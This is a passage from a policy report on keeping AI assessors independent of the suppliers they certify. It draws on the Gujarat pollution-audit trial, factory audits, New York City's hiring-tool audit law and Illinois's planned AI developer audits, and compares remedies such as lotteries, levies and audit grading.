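Electrical certifiers can easily measure the things that injure people, such as current in a handle or the temperature of a cable. AI certification lacks this advantage. For the emergency-call system, the easiest requirement to test is that the score arrives within three seconds. Testing whether the score is right takes a panel of doctors, and finding out whether it helps dispatchers takes a trial. A certifier who charges a fixed price earns more by testing the timing thoroughly and the scores briefly. The scheme's rules could prevent this by requiring doctors to review a minimum number of life-threatening calls before certification.

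## What field studies show about who chooses and pays the assessor

A certifier can also earn more by giving the verdict her client wants. Suppose two firms offer to assess the invented emergency-call system for the same fee, and one is known for failing suppliers. The supplier will prefer the other, so assessors who want to stay in business have a reason to be lenient. Even without a bribe, an assessor may stop testing once the results look good, or accept a weak explanation for a bad one. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) wrote in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that they knew of no audit market in which the audited company didn't hire the auditor directly. They then changed this arrangement for randomly chosen companies in one market and measured the effects.

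### The Gujarat trial

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in India, ordered plants with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly audit, because government inspections had failed to enforce pollution limits. Each plant hired its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure air and wastewater pollution, and report to the state regulator. The regulator could strike off an auditor for false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, would have cost around 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were evidently skipping measurements.

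The trial covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. Duflo and colleagues put about half of them, chosen at random, under a new system for two years:

1. A lottery assigned each plant an auditor, whom the plant had to use.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning the plant, typically about ten days later.
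4. In the second year, the fee depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the repeat checks. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Towards the end, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors there had reported that 93% of plants met the limit for dust in chimney gas, and 73% of their readings were just below it, at three-quarters of the limit or more. In the repeat checks, 59% of the plants exceeded the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit under the old system and about 5% under the new one.

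Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year, and they reported more pollution at the plants they were assigned by lottery. The new system therefore did not simply attract more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audits, an independent survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. Most of the improvement was in wastewater, while the change in air pollution could have been due to chance. The result depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. When Duflo and colleagues limited the influence of the most extreme readings, the effect fell to between 0.11 and 0.14.

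The share of readings within the limit barely rose, because the worst polluters made most of the reductions. They did so because they were far more likely to be penalised. The regulator threatened to close plants or ordered their power cut in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. If nobody penalises an AI supplier whose system narrowly fails, an honest assessor may likewise change little.

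### What the trial cannot separate

Every plant in the new system got the whole package, so the trial can't separate the effects of the lottery, the central fund, the repeat checks and the bonus. There were too few plants to test each part separately. Duflo and colleagues did find that reported pollution at plants under the new system had been falling for a year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations just when the bonus began. This suggests that the bonus made auditors more accurate, though something else could have changed at the same time. The evidence for the repeat checks is weaker. When the colleges finally checked readings under the old system too, auditors who had just been checked there became more accurate.

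The blogger gulzar05 (2015) objected that nobody needed a long and expensive trial to learn that independent auditors are better than ones chosen and paid by the polluter, and called the old system a "disingenuous" baseline. The direction of the result was predictable, but its size and the fall in pollution were not. The old system is also a relevant baseline for AI, because a provider that needs a notified body under the AI Act usually picks and pays it. But the Gujarat audits were an extreme case, since they cost less than the measurements they required. A certifier with a valuable reputation has more to lose from a false certificate than a small auditor in Gujarat, so the same reform would probably improve its work by less.

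Gujarat adopted the lottery statewide in 2015. According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, software now assigns the auditors so that neither the auditors nor the regulator can influence the choice, and plants pay a fixed fee. J-PAL, the research network to which the trial's researchers belong, gives no figures on the accuracy of audits since then. Such figures would be useful because Duflo and colleagues warned that, over a longer period, the people who do the repeat checks might begin to collude with the auditors.

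India's 2025 national rules also assign environmental auditors at random, and a government official's report prevails if the official and an auditor disagree, as LiveLaw's *Green Audits* explains. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that this is not enough, because auditors become lenient when their income depends on satisfied clients, and recommends paying them from a pooled fund.

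### Factory audits for international brands

Much more data exists on audits of working conditions in factories that supply international brands, but it doesn't come from an experiment. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all done by one large auditing company between 2004 and 2009. The auditors looked for violations such as child labour, unpaid wages and blocked fire exits, and found 6.5 per audit on average.

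Audit teams reported about 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid for the audit than when the buyer did. They reported 4% fewer when a member had audited the factory before. The makeup of the team mattered about as much as who paid. All-female teams reported roughly 6% more violations than all-male teams, possibly because most of the workers were women and talked more openly to other women.

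Short and colleagues compared audits of the same factory at different times, so lasting differences between factories can't explain these results. But nobody repeated the audits to find out how many violations there really were. A factory might have had fewer violations in years when it paid. The buyer might also have paid when it was especially worried, and the auditors might have looked harder as a result.

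The 8% is small compared with the change in Gujarat. One possible reason is that the buyers nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay, so a factory that paid had less power over the auditor than a plant in Gujarat did. If so, choosing the auditor matters more than paying. But the two studies measured different things in different industries, so this is only a plausible guess. Even 8% matters if the unreported violation is a locked exit. Short and colleagues cite a factory in Pakistan that burned down in 2012, a few weeks after auditors had certified its working conditions. The fire killed hundreds of workers, and some were trapped behind locked emergency exits.

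### New York City's hiring-tool audits

About 30% of the plants in Gujarat filed no audit report in a given year, under both the old audit system and the new one. Some had closed or changed their products, but others claimed that the rule did not apply to them. Assigning auditors by lottery can't fix this problem, which became the main one when New York City made an AI audit compulsory.

New York City's Local Law 144 covers automated tools that help employers choose whom to hire or promote. Since July 2023, an employer that uses such a tool has had to get an independent bias audit every year, publish the results and tell applicants about the tool, as DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* summarises. For each race and gender category, the auditor calculates an "impact ratio", the share of its members that the tool selects divided by the highest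 share for any category. If a tool selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8.

This audit is weak because a good result doesn't show that the tool recognises good candidates. A tool that selected people at random would also have ratios close to 1. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules also let the auditor decide how to access the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, so two auditors could examine the same tool in very different depth and both comply. A stricter standard for auditors would help with both problems.

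A stricter standard would not affect employers who decide that the law doesn't cover them. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. An employer can say that a recruiter always considers the whole application, and outsiders can't easily check this. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) calls this discretion "unfettered" and cites a count of only 19 published audits in the law's first six months.

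In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. The title refers to the difficulty of interpreting the other employers' silence, since they may have been breaking the law, using no such tool, or using one that they had decided was exempt. Nearly all the published audits had impact ratios above 0.8, a common rule-of-thumb threshold in American discrimination cases. Most tools may be fair, but employers may also have withheld bad results. If 100 employers commissioned audits and the 30 with ratios below 0.8 concluded that their tools were exempt, the public would see only the 70 good audits.

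The state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, reviewed the city's enforcement of the law in December 2025. His staff looked at 32 companies and found 17 potential violations, while the city's department had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that he called the enforcement "ineffective", partly because of how the department handled complaints. The department had particular trouble spotting violations when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor published an audit, according to the comptroller's summary, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). Complaints can't fill this gap, because applicants who don't know that software rejected them have no reason to complain.

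New York could deal with the coverage problem by requiring every large employer to file a short statement on whether it uses such a tool and, if it claims an exemption, why. Failing to file would then be a violation, and the city could check a random sample of the statements. The same applies to the AI Act's exemption for systems that have no material influence on decisions. A supplier of emergency-call software could claim the exemption by describing the score as only a suggestion, and the quality of notified bodies would then not matter.

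### Comparing the remedies

Once the law clearly covers a system, regulators have several ways to weaken the tie between assessor and client.

| Remedy | Main cost | Best objection |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery: an authority draws the assessor from an approved list | Each new assessor has to learn the system | A lottery among poor assessors picks a poor assessor |
| Levy: suppliers pay into a fund, which pays assessors a fixed fee | Someone has to run the fund and set the fee | With a guaranteed fee, an assessor earns most by doing as little as possible |
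| Insurer as client: the supplier's insurer hires the assessor | Higher premiums | The insurer worries only about harm that leads to claims |
| Rotation: the supplier has to change assessors every few years | The new assessor repeats much of the old one's work | The new assessor wants to please clients too |
| Overseer: a body inspects assessors and can disqualify them | Staff at least as skilled as the assessors | The overseer may come to protect the profession |
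| Public assessors: government employees do the work | Salaries that can compete with those of AI companies | Tight budgets create queues, and politicians can interfere |
| Liability: victims can sue over a false certificate | Assessors buy insurance and raise their fees | Courts take years, and many victims never learn what harmed them |

Some of these measures work only in combination. Duflo and colleagues point out that auditors who were paid more but never checked could simply keep the extra money, and that with repeat checks but no lottery, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency. A lottery achieves little if the fee doesn't cover the cost of the work. The full package cost about $1,300 per plant. Duflo and colleagues estimate the benefits of cleaner air and water at $7,300, but call that figure tentative.

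For the emergency-call system, suppose 50 suppliers each pay €100,000 a year into a fund, which is 0.5% of turnover for a supplier with €20 million. The fund could pay for 50 assessments at €80,000 each and repeat ten of them, with €200,000 left for administration. Repeat checks should work even better for software than for chimneys, because the second assessor can test a saved copy of the same system, while a chimney's pollution can change in the ten days between readings.

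If the overseer repeats a random 20% of assessments and always recognises a false one, an assessor who falsifies five reports has a 67% chance of being caught. An assessor who falsifies only one has a 20% chance, so the penalty must be more than five times what she would gain to deter her. If a lenient report secures a contract worth €50,000 in profit, she must stand to lose more than €250,000. Few fines on individual assessors are that large, but losing her accreditation might cost her that much.

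There is less evidence for rotation. Short and colleagues found only a 4% difference for returning auditors, and Gujarat's three-year limit did not prevent widespread false reports. For complex work, Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year, because an auditor needs time to learn a client's books. An assessor of an AI system that changes every month probably needs even longer. It may be better to keep the same firm for several years and replace some of its staff, since Short and colleagues measured familiarity between individual auditors and factories.

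Public assessors avoid the commercial conflict of interest altogether, but Gujarat turned to private auditors because its public inspectors had not enforced pollution limits. Overseeing private auditors takes fewer officials than inspecting companies directly. In the United States, a 2002 law created a non-profit body that decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and fines them. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, whose standards would need government approval. They also recommend disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and audit firms.

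A simpler remedy for emergency-call software would be for the dispatch centre to hire the assessor, as buyers did in many of the factory audits. But a centre that has trained its staff on one system can't easily switch to another. In a mathematical model from Burnat and Davidson's *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026), a customer who can't credibly threaten to leave gains little from finding faults, so it puts less effort into looking for them. The supplier then does whatever the purchasing rules visibly require and spends too little on preventing harm.

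In the model's worked example, the chance of harm is 60% if the supplier does nothing. With a heavily locked-in customer and no independent audits, the supplier reduces it to 37%. Easier switching lowers it to 27%, and adding strong independent audit rights lowers it to zero. The numbers are illustrative, and the model takes the strength of independent auditing as given, so it doesn't show how to keep an auditor honest. It does support making suppliers liable for the harm itself, because the threat of liability doesn't depend on what the supplier lets an auditor see, although the victim still has to discover the harm and its cause.

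Insurers might discover careless auditing sooner than individual victims, since they see claims from many customers. But an insurer paid for one of the favourable audits of the Peanut Corporation of America's plant, so having an insurer as the client doesn't guarantee a careful auditor. Some insurers would rather exclude AI from their policies than learn how to assess it. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide quickly which exclusions they will allow, and to require explicit cover for AI risks when they buy from leading developers.

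### Grading the assessor's tools and evidence

An assessor chosen by lottery and paid from a levy may still depend on the provider in other ways. She may use an AI tool built on the provider's model, or rely on logs that the provider can edit. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose grading an audit from 0 to 3 on each of three kinds of independence: who controls the auditor, how many technical components the auditor's AI tools share with the audited system, and who could have altered the evidence. The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three.

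On the control scale, a company that reviews itself scores 0, a second team in the same reporting line scores 1, a separate organisation that the company pays scores 2, and one that somebody else appoints and pays, with enforceable rights of access, scores 3. Gujarat's old auditors would have scored 2, yet they falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The difference between 2 and 3 may therefore matter far more than a single point suggests.

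The component grade covers the model family, its training data, software tools, safety filters and hosting. An AI reviewer that shares these with the audited system tends to miss the same faults, and adding more such reviewers helps little, as with the AI reviewers of sampled calls. If nobody will disclose which model a tool runs on, the auditor can't count the tool as independent.

Suppose the supplier of the emergency-call system hires the assessor, her AI reviewer runs on the same language model as the system, and she relies on the supplier's logs. Her grades are 2, 0 and 1, so the audit gets the lowest, 0. If she has doctors repeat the important checks and an outside witness holds fingerprints of the logs, the audit's grade rises to 2. To reach 3, someone other than the supplier would have to appoint and pay her, and protected hardware would have to produce the records.

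Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate that an internal audit with a human team, a second AI agent and the provider's logs would reveal only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect. This figure depends on assumptions rather than measurements, including that 90% of the second agent's misses share a cause with the first agent's. The scheme also hides differences between assessors because the lowest of its three grades sets the overall grade. An assessor who replaces the supplier's logs with tamper-evident ones still gets 0 if her AI reviewer shares the system's model. A certificate should therefore print all three grades. Still, the scheme detects shared models, which a rule about fees would miss, and asking which model an assessor's tools run on takes almost no effort.

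### The supply of assessors

All of these remedies require competent assessors, and there are few. From 2028, Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year. Bramwell (2026) objects in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the law "describes a profession that does not exist". This is largely true, because the profession has no common qualification or agreed methods, but many of the necessary skills already exist. Accountants know how to check whether a company follows its own procedures, security firms know how to break into systems, and organisations such as METR know how to test models. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors with different skills form consortia or subcontract to one another. They also propose an accreditation programme with several levels and specialist endorsements.

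Illinois also needs fewer auditors than the objection implies, because its law covers only the largest developers. If ten developers each needed eight auditors for six months, 40 people working full-time for a year could do the work. Requiring outside assessment of every system on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses would take far more people, and a shortage of assessors could create a queue like the one for medical-device certificates.

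Better pay would attract some qualified assessors. In both years of the Gujarat trial, more auditors volunteered for the new system than it could use, since the fee covered the cost of proper work. But those auditors were already qualified, while higher fees for AI assessors would at first mostly draw people away from AI companies and government institutes. Training takes longer but increases the number of qualified people. In the factory audits, teams whose best-trained member had taken nine of the company's courses found about one more violation per audit than teams where that member had taken two. Graduate degrees made no clear difference. If the same holds for AI, practical courses on reading test logs or planning a sample could produce useful assessors sooner than new university programmes.

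Independence rules make the shortage worse in the short term. Many people who understand large language models have worked for the companies that build them, so a two-year waiting period would exclude some of the best candidates. A small pool also weakens the lottery. If a country has four qualified assessors of emergency-call systems and two of them recently advised the supplier, only the other two can be drawn, and the supplier has good reason to stay on friendly terms with both.
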